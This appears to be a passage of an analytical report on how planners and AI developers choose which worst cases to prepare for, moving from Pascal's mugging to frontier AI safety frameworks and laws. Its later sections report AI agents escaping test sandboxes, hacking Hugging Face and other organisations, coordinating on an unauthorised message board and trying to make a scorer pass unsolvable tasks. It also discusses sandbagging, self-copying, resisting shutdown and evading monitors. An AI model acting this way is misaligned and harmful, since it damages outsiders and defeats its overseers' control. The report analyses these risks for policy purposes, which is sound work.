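Petra Kosonen's work on money pumps raises a related problem. In a money pump, a person willingly accepts each trade in a series but ends up worse off whatever happens. Suppose a town's planner ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 and holds a contract for heavy pumps. The pumps would save £1 billion if the dam failed, which could happen only in a wet winter. The chance of a wet winter is 1 in 4, and the chance that the dam fails in one is 1 in 500, so the overall chance of failure is 1 in 2,000. The planner ignores it and pays £10,000 to swap the pumps for sandbags, which would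 save £100,000 in any wet winter. If the winter turns out wet, the chance of dam failure rises to 1 in 500, which is above the threshold, and the planner pays another £10,000 to get the pumps back. If the winter is dry, the town needs neither pumps nor sandbags but has still lost the first £10,000.

A planner who foresaw the second trade could refuse the first. The town would be better off, but the planner would be keeping pumps for a danger that the rule excludes from consideration.

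A threshold also gives strange results for probabilities close to it. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) revise the simple version so that it applies to the most extreme outcomes, rather than to any outcome described in enough detail to be improbable. But if the threshold is 1 in a million, the revised rule still requires a planner to prefer a risk just below 1 in a million of killing everyone on Earth to a risk just above it of killing one person. Above the threshold, the mugger's arithmetic still applies, so he can succeed by making his threat slightly more believable.

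### Putting a ceiling on value

Another defence accepts the tiny probability and limits the stake. If badness has a ceiling, the mugger can't keep adding victims to make up for his lack of credibility. One invented formula for the badness of N deaths is

badness = 10 billion × N / (N + 10 billion)

A thousand deaths count as almost exactly 1,000, and 10 billion deaths count as 5 billion. No number of deaths counts as more than 10 billion.

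At Pascal's probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the most the mugger can threaten is an expected loss of one millionth of a life. A government willing to spend $10 million to save a life should pay up to $10 to avoid that loss, so it should still hand over the five dollars. The ceiling does protect the government if officials then decide that the man is a hundred times less credible, because the threat is then worth only ten cents and he can't make up the difference by threatening a larger harm.

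Beckstead and Thomas find ceilings hard to believe, especially for harms. An extra year of suffering doesn't seem to become less bad because many other people have suffered. A ceiling also makes our choices depend on distant events we can't affect. Under the formula above, if a trillion people had already died in a remote galaxy, one more death here would count about a ten-thousandth as much as it ordinarily would.

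For very large harms, a ceiling also encourages gambling. Suppose a planner can accept the certain loss of 10 billion lives or toss a coin, losing nobody on heads and 10^80 lives on tails. The certain loss has a badness of 5 billion. Losing 10^80 lives has a badness of just under 10 billion, so the coin toss has an expected badness of just under 5 billion. The planner therefore tosses the coin, which is reasoning most people would not want from someone in charge of a nuclear arsenal.

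A ceiling on value doesn't stop tiny chances from dictating the plan either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that past generations hid a history as bad as ours. If the theory is false, the world is already so good that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. A planner who accepts the ceiling might therefore prefer an action that helps a few people only if the theory is true to one that helps everyone alive only if it is false.

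### Opposite possibilities

The mugger asks Pascal to consider what might happen if he refuses, but not what might happen if he pays. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson studied this kind of one-sidedness in debates about nanotechnology. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, defines a mere possibility argument as one that draws a conclusion from the mere possibility that an action may lead to certain consequences. The negative version has three lines:

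- A can lead to B.
- B should not happen.
- So we should not do A.

Such arguments are sometimes good. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a pistol and is about to fire it at his own head for fun, "it could be loaded" is reason enough to stop him, even if nobody has any reason to think it is. But almost any action, or inaction, could cause a quarrel that eventually leads to a war.

Hansson proposes two tests:

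- The test of alternative effects asks whether the same action could lead to an opposite result that is no less plausible and at least as important. Brain implants might let someone control people's behaviour, but they might also let paralysed people move again.
- The test of alternative causes asks whether the feared result is no less plausible without the action. Critics said that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might any other useful technology that got the money instead.

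An argument that fails either test gives no reason to act. Both tests require people to look for possibilities that nobody has mentioned, which is a good habit after hearing a frightening story.

The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar point by comparing strong versions of the precautionary principle to Pascal's wager. Critics of the wager have long replied that there are many possible gods, including some who would punish belief. In the same way, if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough reason to ban an activity, the possibility that the ban would cause a catastrophe is enough reason not to ban it. Hiller and Hasan apply this reply to the mugger, who draws attention to one remote possibility without mentioning its opposite. Another stranger might reward Pascal just as generously for refusing, and Pascal has no reason to think this less likely.

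This doesn't let people ignore every small risk. Hiller and Hasan compare how likely an outcome is under each choice. They point out that driving a car is slightly more likely to make the climate worse than better, so the two possibilities don't cancel. Their comparison also means that a danger can't be dismissed by splitting it into many unlikely variants. If a mugger's possible blows are divided by the quadrillionth of a second in which they would land, each one is extremely unlikely, but stepping away makes every one of them less likely still.

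Yudkowsky had already objected that finite possibilities would have to cancel exactly. Suppose that 10^40 lives are at stake and that refusing raises the chance of losing them by 1 in 10^30. The expected difference is 10 billion lives. One early commenter on his post argued that people keep their word more often than chance, which would be more than enough to prevent exact cancellation. Hiller and Hasan reply that, from Pascal's perspective, neither side has the greater expected value. But Pascal can lack any reason to think one side is greater without knowing that they are equal. With stakes this large, they cancel only if the chance of losing the lives is the same to thirty or forty decimal places whether he complies or refuses.

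Hansson, who wants to avoid relying on probabilities, explains in a note that one possibility is "not less plausible" than another if it is at least as plausible or if people can't tell which is more plausible. The second condition is easy to meet under deep uncertainty, when people often can't compare the plausibility of two outcomes. Anyone who wants to dismiss a serious danger may therefore only need to describe an equally important benefit that nobody can assess. In a note to *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz calls symmetry arguments weak and preliminary because fuller analysis will replace them, and they do seem best used as a first filter.

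### Conditions for worst-case reasoning

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), defends planning for the worst case only when certain conditions hold. He takes three of them from John Rawls, who used worst-case reasoning in his theory of justice:

- The planner has no reliable information about the probabilities.
- The planner cares little about what could be gained beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
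- The other options could have outcomes that the planner cannot accept.

These conditions exclude many bad uses of worst-case thinking. A government that considered invading Iraq to prevent an attack could not have claimed that invasion guaranteed a tolerable minimum. But the mugger seems to meet all three conditions. Nobody has reliable information about his powers, five dollars is a trivial sum, and nobody could accept the deaths he threatens. (His victim could reply that paying guarantees nothing, which is a version of the symmetry argument.)

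Gardiner also requires that the outcomes under consideration be realistic in some appropriate sense, so that planners respond only to credible threats. But under his first condition the planner has no reliable probabilities, which makes it hard to say what counts as credible. If "realistic" means "not too unlikely", the planner needs at least a rough probability after all. If it means that someone can explain how the harm would happen, Gardiner's principle needs a rule like mechanism-based screening to identify those outcomes. His conditions show when caution is reasonable only after someone has decided which outcomes to consider.

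### Why every escape has a price

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem extends beyond expected value. They describe a dying man who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. The man accepts, and the devil keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks good on its own, but after 50,000 of them the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a chance of less than 1 in 10^21, and he dies that night.

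They prove that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three properties:

- It is reckless. For any finite payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however tiny, there is a finite payoff so large that having that chance of it is better than getting the first payoff for certain.
- It is timid. However strictly we define a slight difference in probability, there is some payoff and some pair of slightly different probabilities such that having the payoff at the higher probability is no worse than having any finite payoff, however large, at the lower one.
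- It is non-transitive. It ranks some A above B and B above C, but does not rank A above C.

If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Repeating this trade leads from a certain payoff to a far larger one with an arbitrarily small probability, and each step is an improvement. If the theory is also transitive, the final gamble is better than the certain payoff, so the theory is reckless.

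The same argument works for harms. Most planners would judge a 99.9 per cent chance of ten deaths to be worse than one certain death, and a 99.8 per cent chance of a hundred deaths to be worse still. Unless they reject some step in this sequence or give up transitivity, they must conclude that some minute chance of an astronomical number of deaths is worse than one certain death. The mugger only asks them to act on that conclusion. To refuse him on principle, they have to say that at some point a slight fall in probability matters more than any increase in deaths.

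Probability thresholds and ceilings on value are both forms of timidity, so objections to them also count against timidity. Symmetry arguments don't escape the trilemma, because the devil's trades involve no offsetting chances. They can only show that real choices are rarely that simple.

Recklessness also has implausible consequences. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person can construct a gamble that is better than every prize it could yield, which makes little sense. With some modest further assumptions, a reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite prize, however small, to any finite prize for certain. This leads back to Pascal's original wager, including the problem of choosing among rival gods.

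Wilkinson nevertheless defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. He compares spending $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain with spending it on speculative research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful future lives possible. Like most people, he finds it counterintuitive to prefer the research. But he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities, because people reason badly even about probabilities that are not very small. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than an operation with no risk.

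He also argues that the alternatives are worse. He opens with a version of the devil's trades, though he admits that some readers would rather reject one of the trades than accept fanaticism. He puts more weight on a strange implication that Beckstead and Thomas describe, that someone who rejects fanaticism might have to learn what happened in ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today. He does not assume that people should maximise expected value, so rejecting that theory is not enough to refute his argument.

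Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, found that the general principles behind the arguments about remote events conflict with fanaticism itself, though more restricted principles can still support it. Fanaticism and its rivals all have implications that are very hard to accept, so a government probably shouldn't spend much public money based on any one of these views.

### The stopping rules against the mugger

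None of the rules proposed for possibilistic planning stops the mugger in every form without a cost.

| Rule | What happens to the mugger | Price or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Betz's classification | He stays in the plan, because nobody has refuted his story | The planner has no ground for refusing him |
| Curry's count of extreme assumptions | She excludes him if she counts his powers and his honesty separately | He can merge them into one assumption |
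| Probability cut-off | Below the line, he gets nothing | He can come back just above it with any stake he likes |
| Known mechanism | He gets nothing until he can explain the magic | Planners also miss harms that nobody can explain yet |
| Scenario ensemble with a break-even test | He probably passes | His stake pushes the break-even probability close to zero |
| Fixed budget for general capabilities | He can take no more than the budget | Without a ceiling on scores, he can take all of it |

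The break-even test does worst. If the mugger threatened all 8 billion people on Earth, and a government valued each life at $10 million, paying five dollars would be worthwhile at any probability above

$5 / (8 billion × $10 million) ≈ 1 in 16 quadrillion

No expert can tell whether the chance that a stranger has magic powers is above or below that level. Scenario ensembles exclude such cases only because planners decide beforehand to leave them out.

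Scoring scales happen to give some protection because they cap how much any harm can count. Davis marked military forces out of 10, and British officials give their highest impact score to anything that kills more than 1,000 people. A mugger who threatens a trillion deaths in Britain therefore gets the same score for deaths as a flood that kills more than 1,000 people, and the lowest score for likelihood. Such coarse scales make catastrophes hard to compare, but once a threat has the top score, claiming more deaths can't make it count for more.

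Requiring a mechanism works very well against threats that depend on magic, but much less well against the mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021). He asks for a pint, relying on plausible claims about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it. His story breaks no physical law, and he could state every step. A probability cut-off would stop him, but a planner who had adopted a mechanism test to avoid estimating probabilities would have no reply. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of his possibilities cancel out, since buying the pint might just as easily harm the future as help it.

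A planner can also ask whether the calculation itself is reliable. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and they discuss how far this would help him avoid future muggings. The possibility of such mistakes is at least a reason to distrust an answer that depends on the sixteenth decimal place of a guess. But a mistake could lie in either direction, so allowing for mistakes doesn't make it certain that paying the mugger is wrong.

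### Is AI catastrophe a Pascalian case?

Critics sometimes compare warnings about AI to the mugger, because the warnings also involve a speculative story and an enormous loss. The usual reply is that informed people do not think the probability is tiny. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals in late 2023, the median answer to one question was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave a median of 3 per cent for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, gave 0.38 per cent, which is still about 38 trillion times the probability that Pascal gave his mugger.

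Both surveys are old for such a fast-moving field. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey answered it, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. But correcting for this would not lower the estimate from 5 per cent to 1 in a quadrillion. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Pascal's mugging*, criticises the occasional use of the term for any high-stakes case, whatever its probability. Yudkowsky, who considers an AI catastrophe likely, has said that people should not use tiny probabilities of large effects to argue for reducing such risks.

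A decision about a precaution depends on how much it would lower the risk, which can be far less than the risk itself. A $10 billion programme that cut a 1 per cent risk by a tenth would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, and governments often treat such a chance as worth acting on. A donor who paid $10,000 of the cost might claim credit for a chance of 1 in a billion. Although that sounds more like the mugger, the entry compares such work to voting, where one person is also very unlikely to decide the result. The comparison with the mugger is even weaker for governments, because they decide on whole programmes.

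Narayanan and Kapoor make a better objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Forecasters can base a probability on the record of similar events, on a well-tested theory or on their own judgement. There is no such record or theory for extinction caused by AI, so the published figures are based on judgement. A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their very small probabilities are accurate. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty for a forecast is the square of its error, so someone who gives 1 per cent to an event that never happens loses 0.0001 points, and someone who gives it 1 in a million loses almost nothing. A tournament would have to include a vast number of such questions to show which of them was better calibrated.

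This is a strong reason not to base a policy on the difference between 0.4 and 5 per cent, but a much weaker reason to call the risk Pascalian. Calling it Pascalian assumes that the probability is tiny, which is also an estimate and needs a record or a theory behind it as much as "5 per cent" does. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports treating the probability as deeply uncertain, not as close to zero.

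Deep uncertainty can still leave planners vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of enormous harm dictates the plan. If they decide they know nothing about the probability, they have only the size of the loss to guide them, and no precaution looks too expensive. People who want costly measures against AI therefore need evidence about how a catastrophe could happen and how much the measures would help.

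Hansson's tests are useful for judging the measures themselves. Someone who wants to halt AI research because it could end humanity has to consider that AI might also help prevent another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. It is hard to show which possibility deserves more weight. A requirement to report AI incidents raises no comparable risk of catastrophe, so a government can judge it by its ordinary costs.

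## Which AI worst cases do developers and governments select now?

AI developers have already had to write stopping rules. Several publish policies that set out which dangers they test their models for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them.

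Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI "tracks" a dangerous ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Tracking means testing each major new model for the ability and preparing safeguards in advance.

| Criterion | What it requires | A risk it admits | A risk it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from advanced AI to severe harm | A model coaches a beginner through making a known pathogen | A harm whose cause nobody can yet describe |
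| Measurable | Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the danger | A model breaks into well-defended computers | A model helps to build a nuclear weapon |
| Severe | Thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars | An engineered epidemic | A poisoning that kills 200 people |
| Net new | Nobody could have done it at that scale or cost, or with so little skill, using the tools of 2021 | A beginner makes a nerve agent | A state laboratory makes one |
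| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can undo it | The release of a contagious disease | A slow decline in students' writing, which schools could reverse |

In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking the risk that its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It said that it could not fully study this risk without classified information, and that anyone trying to build such a weapon also faces physical barriers, such as getting the nuclear material. It now tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

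A danger meets the plausibility criterion if there is a causal chain leading to it, however unlikely the danger is. Mechanism-based screening also requires a causal chain, but the plausibility criterion doesn't require a test of each link, so it is easy to meet. Clarke's five-minute war over Karachi would meet it if a forged video replaced the asteroid. The other four criteria account for most exclusions.

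OpenAI's severity floor was vaguer in 2023, when its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* covered severe harm to "many individuals", where the new version says thousands. The new version also drops persuasion, which OpenAI says does not fit the criteria and now handles through usage rules and investigations of misuse. But a floor measured only in casualties and dollars will tend to miss political harm, because an AI-written propaganda campaign could swing an election without injuring anyone.

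The novelty criterion depends on how someone describes the harm. Criminals could already send a million fraudulent emails in 2021, but if AI lets them do it for a tenth of the cost, the fraud counts as new "for that cost". An analyst can therefore make almost any harm new by specifying a low enough price. The fixed date is still useful because it stops developers from calling a danger old just because last year's AI models already created it. Another clause partly undoes this by letting OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, publicly say that it is relaxing its safeguards, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

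Ozone loss would probably have failed the last criterion, because it was slow and governments could still limit it. OpenAI can reasonably say that slow, reversible harms leave time to respond, but that time helps only if somebody is watching for the harms and the people who could fix them agree to do so.

### Dangers that nobody can test for

A danger has to pass all five tests, so one that could kill millions is left out if nobody can measure it. Measurability has nothing to do with how bad or how likely a danger is, which is the main objection to using it as a test.

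OpenAI's requirement is understandable, because its safeguards take effect when a model crosses a threshold and it wants tests with high precision and high recall. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous and a test flags 12, including 9 of the dangerous ones, its precision is 75 per cent (9/12) and its recall is 90 per cent (9/10). Without a test, executives could declare any model safe, and outsiders would have nothing to check.

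But nobody can calculate these figures for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no confirmed cases to count. OpenAI's testers measure proxies instead, such as how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. The framework also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to make it do more. So even the dangers OpenAI tracks can be measured only roughly.

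The measurability criterion works worst for a model that hides its abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company complies with new laws, sorts models into tiers by the risk that humans will lose control of them. The top tier describes a model so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" its evasion of human control. A reassuring test result from such a model would prove little. Testers can instruct a model to hide something and see whether their monitors catch it, but this shows much less about what the model would do unprompted than about what it can do when asked.

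OpenAI does not forget about the abilities it can't yet measure. It puts some of them in five "research categories":

- carrying out long tasks without human direction;
- deliberately underperforming on tests, which researchers call sandbagging;
- surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown;
- undermining safeguards;
- helping with nuclear or radiological weapons.

OpenAI promises to study these risks and develop tests for them. Some already affect its decisions. For example, if testers suspect sandbagging, they can replace the model's score with a cautious upper estimate. This approach is close to Katzav's suggestion that some possibilities deserve research before action, but OpenAI's research has no deadline. For a model that could copy itself and resist shutdown, the listed response is to make that ability a tracked category. Under its criteria, OpenAI would do this only once someone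 could measure the ability.

The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out a related gap: of the tracked categories, only cyberattacks trigger safeguards against a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The commentary therefore expresses particular concern about where OpenAI sets the cyber threshold. A model could be a poor hacker and still be good at deceiving the people who supervise it.

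OpenAI handles doubt quite differently once it tracks a danger. It has treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) took this approach to an upcoming model, Astra, announcing that it might have reached the highest cyber threshold. Inside a tracked category, OpenAI follows something like Betz's modal falsificationism and assumes a danger until somebody refutes it, so uncertainty about hacking leads to more safeguards. When it chooses which categories to track, it is closer to modal verificationism. It waits until somebody can describe and measure the danger, so uncertainty about self-copying leads to more research.

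A more recent proposal would rely less on particular scenarios. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI suggested in November 2026 that developers base capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation to a model's IQ, and says passing the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model.

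Unlike the five criteria, a limit on general ability could guard against dangers that nobody has described. But two models with the same perplexity, meaning that they predict text equally well, may differ greatly in their goals and in the tools they can use. Perplexity is easy to measure partly because it isn't closely tied to any particular harm.

### The unfinished revision

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached "Critical", the higher of the framework's two thresholds. It also said it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

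On 18 August 2026, after a security incident involving its models, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would change its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity under the existing framework, described the model's safeguards, and judged them sufficient for release. OpenAI had paused or delayed parts of the work, but it seems to have reached the Critical threshold before it finished updating the framework.

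The revision has so far changed how OpenAI trains and releases models more than which dangers it selects. The announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes a review before a model moves to the next stage and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The five criteria of 2025 therefore still appear to apply in December 2026.

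OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject its advice under the oversight of a board committee. It is disputed who does the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

The 2023 version set up a process for identifying unknown risks, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary in a database of AI policies. That process may have been worth keeping. The 2025 version has no section on identifying unknown risks, although it promises to review the categories periodically.

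### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names the abilities that worry it instead of publishing general criteria. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the first edition of version 3 by a British research centre, describes what Anthropic commits to do at several thresholds, whatever its competitors do:

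- If a model could help make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic keeps strong protections in place, such as filters on what the model says and controls on who may use it.
- If a model has the opportunity for high-stakes sabotage, Anthropic reports on its abilities and on how the company monitors it.
- If a model can automate research and development, Anthropic pursues the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap.

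Selecting a worst case can commit a developer to defences, as with weapons, or to an explanation, as with sabotage. Criminals' use of models to hack is not on this short list, though OpenAI tracks it.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that the policy's fundamental design principle is flexibility and that the change from version 2 broke promises people had relied on. Anthropic says it loosened the rules because its thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Even for weapons, a measurable category, the measurements were inconclusive. Anthropic's models could pass the readily available tests of biological knowledge, but this was not enough evidence to convince the public that the risk was high.

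Anthropic now relies more on risk reports, in which it argues from all the evidence it has. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on sabotage for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. A report can cover dangers that no single test resolves, which is an advantage over OpenAI's criterion. But its writers can also reach almost any conclusion they want, so the policy's provisions for outside reviewers are important.

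Anthropic's version history also shows that a developer can quietly remove a worst case. In May 2025 it amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic first applied the standard to a model eight days after the change. Defending against such insiders is very hard, and the company may have been right to stop claiming that it could, but that difficulty does not show that the threat was implausible.

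Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025, identifies foreseeable routes by which a model could cause severe harm and defines the minimum ability a model would need for each. This is also mechanism-based screening. It includes harmful manipulation, such as a model that systematically changes people's beliefs in high-stakes situations, but excludes harms that don't depend on one dangerous ability, such as the gradual loss of jobs. Five months earlier, OpenAI, which uses a similar method, had removed persuasion, much the same danger, from its own framework.

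OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 as a source for its criteria. Meta required an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It had no separate criterion of measurability, but a plausible outcome needed a scenario that testers could simulate, which is nearly the same requirement. Meta's framework included an automated break-in to a well-protected company network. It covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so it excluded an AI system that escapes human control.

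### What the laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also have one of these causes:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
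- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. The law does not tell them how much risk to accept.

This floor is far lower than OpenAI's. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would count in California but not under the Preparedness Framework. But California's list of causes excludes bad medical advice from a chatbot and cyberattacks in which a human hacker directs every step, even if they kill more than 50 people.

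The words "single incident" bring back the problem of splitting one event into many. Suppose that an AI system, acting alone, steals $400 from each of 5 million people, for a total of $2 billion. The thefts count as a catastrophe only if lawyers treat them as one fraud rather than 5 million separate thefts.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The legislature then amended the act to follow California's law closely, so a developer that operates in both states can use much the same list of worst cases. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

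The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a broader approach. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of human control.

Developers must then look for other risks by considering how the model could damage public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Nothing else in these documents responds as directly to the worry that a fixed list will miss something. This second step covers, for example, the risk that a model discriminates against millions of job applicants, if the developer judges the effect large enough. It excludes risks that are not specific to the most capable models.

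OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the California law and the EU code. Because of these rules, the framework covers nuclear weapons and manipulation, two dangers that OpenAI had dropped and does not track under its own criteria. But the framework lists only the four risks that the code specifies, which suggests that the search for others has not yet led OpenAI to add a category.

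Being on the list also doesn't guarantee that a risk is defined in detail. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, with examples of each, but it provides no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach to that risk exploratory. It says that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing beforehand. That may well be true, since an influence campaign depends on how people use a model and who sees the results. But it means a measurability test still applies in practice, even where the law doesn't contain one.

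### Governments' own planning

The British government's 2023 risk register classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually weakens the economy, society or national security. Officials wrote reasonable worst cases for sudden emergencies but not for chronic risks, which they have covered in a separate analysis since 2025. AI itself therefore has no likelihood or impact score in the public register.

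This omission matters less than it seems to, because the register includes cyberattacks on infrastructure, pandemics and other emergencies that AI might help to cause. A hospital that loses power in a cyberattack needs generators whether or not the attacker used AI. But this approach leaves out cases in which AI changes the response as well as the cause, such as a system that copies itself while officials are trying to shut it down.

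The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, says that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act before the evidence is clear, they may adopt measures that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may occur first. This is Betz's choice between two mistakes, applied to policies instead of scenarios. The report favours several layers of protection, and general resilience for when those layers fail. This is sensible when experts disagree, but the report offers no stopping rule, so governments must still decide which dangers to protect against first.

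### Who decides, and what brings a risk back?

| Rule | Severity floor | Plausibility or evidence test | Novelty test | Who decides | How a dropped risk returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of casualties, or hundreds of billions of dollars | A causal pathway and a workable test | Not possible with 2021 tools | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | Periodic review, or significant new information |
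| Anthropic | No single figure | The company's judgement, argued in risk reports | No general test | The company, with some outside review | A new version or risk report |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | "Severe harm", without a figure | A foreseeable route to harm | No separate test | The company | Periodic review |
| Meta (2025) | "Catastrophic", without a figure | A causal pathway that testers can simulate | Not possible with 2021 tools | The company | A new version |
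| California and New York | More than 50 casualties, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Foreseeable and material, with a listed cause | Leaves out information already public elsewhere | Legislators write the list and developers apply it | Legislators amend the law |
| EU code | A significant effect on the EU market, without a figure | Four listed risks, plus any that the developer identifies | Specific to the most capable models | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office | The developer's next assessment |
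| UK risk register | None for chronic risks | Officials' judgement | None | Officials | A revised assessment |

None of these rules uses a numerical probability to decide which kinds of danger count. Most combine a severity floor with some version of mechanism-based screening. A company considers likelihood later, when it decides whether the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable, and it does so without publishing a number.

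In most rows the company that wants to release the model also judges whether a danger qualifies. It knows the model best, but it benefits from a narrow rule, just as a nuclear operator benefits from a narrow definition of precedent. A developer can't remove a cause from the California list by editing a footnote, but the list is also slower to change when somebody discovers a new danger.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains the most useful provision for bringing a risk back into consideration. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it must record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. It must also decide every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. CERN's records on black holes would have been clearer if it had done the same. But the provision covers only risks that OpenAI has already assessed, and the Preparedness Framework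 does not require a similar record for dangers that were never made one of its categories.

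## How do the rules perform on actual AI cases?

In July 2026 three organisations reported or discovered that AI agents had attacked outsiders during tests of the agents' hacking ability. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. For each of the five kinds of stopping rule, would a planner who followed it in 2025 have prepared for such an event?

Three other cases are harder to judge: AI that helps novices with dangerous biology, AI that causes human extinction, and AI that does harm in a way nobody has thought of. The verdicts on all four cases are judgements about how the rules would apply, not findings by the organisations involved.

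### The 2026 agent incidents

In the largest incident, OpenAI gave its agents hacking exercises in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident on 21 July.

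METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their exercises worked. Many had exercises that, by mistake, had no solution, and they were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, though they say these tools were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

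OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic at first called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make models behave as their developers intend.

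Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and revised its explanation. It concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

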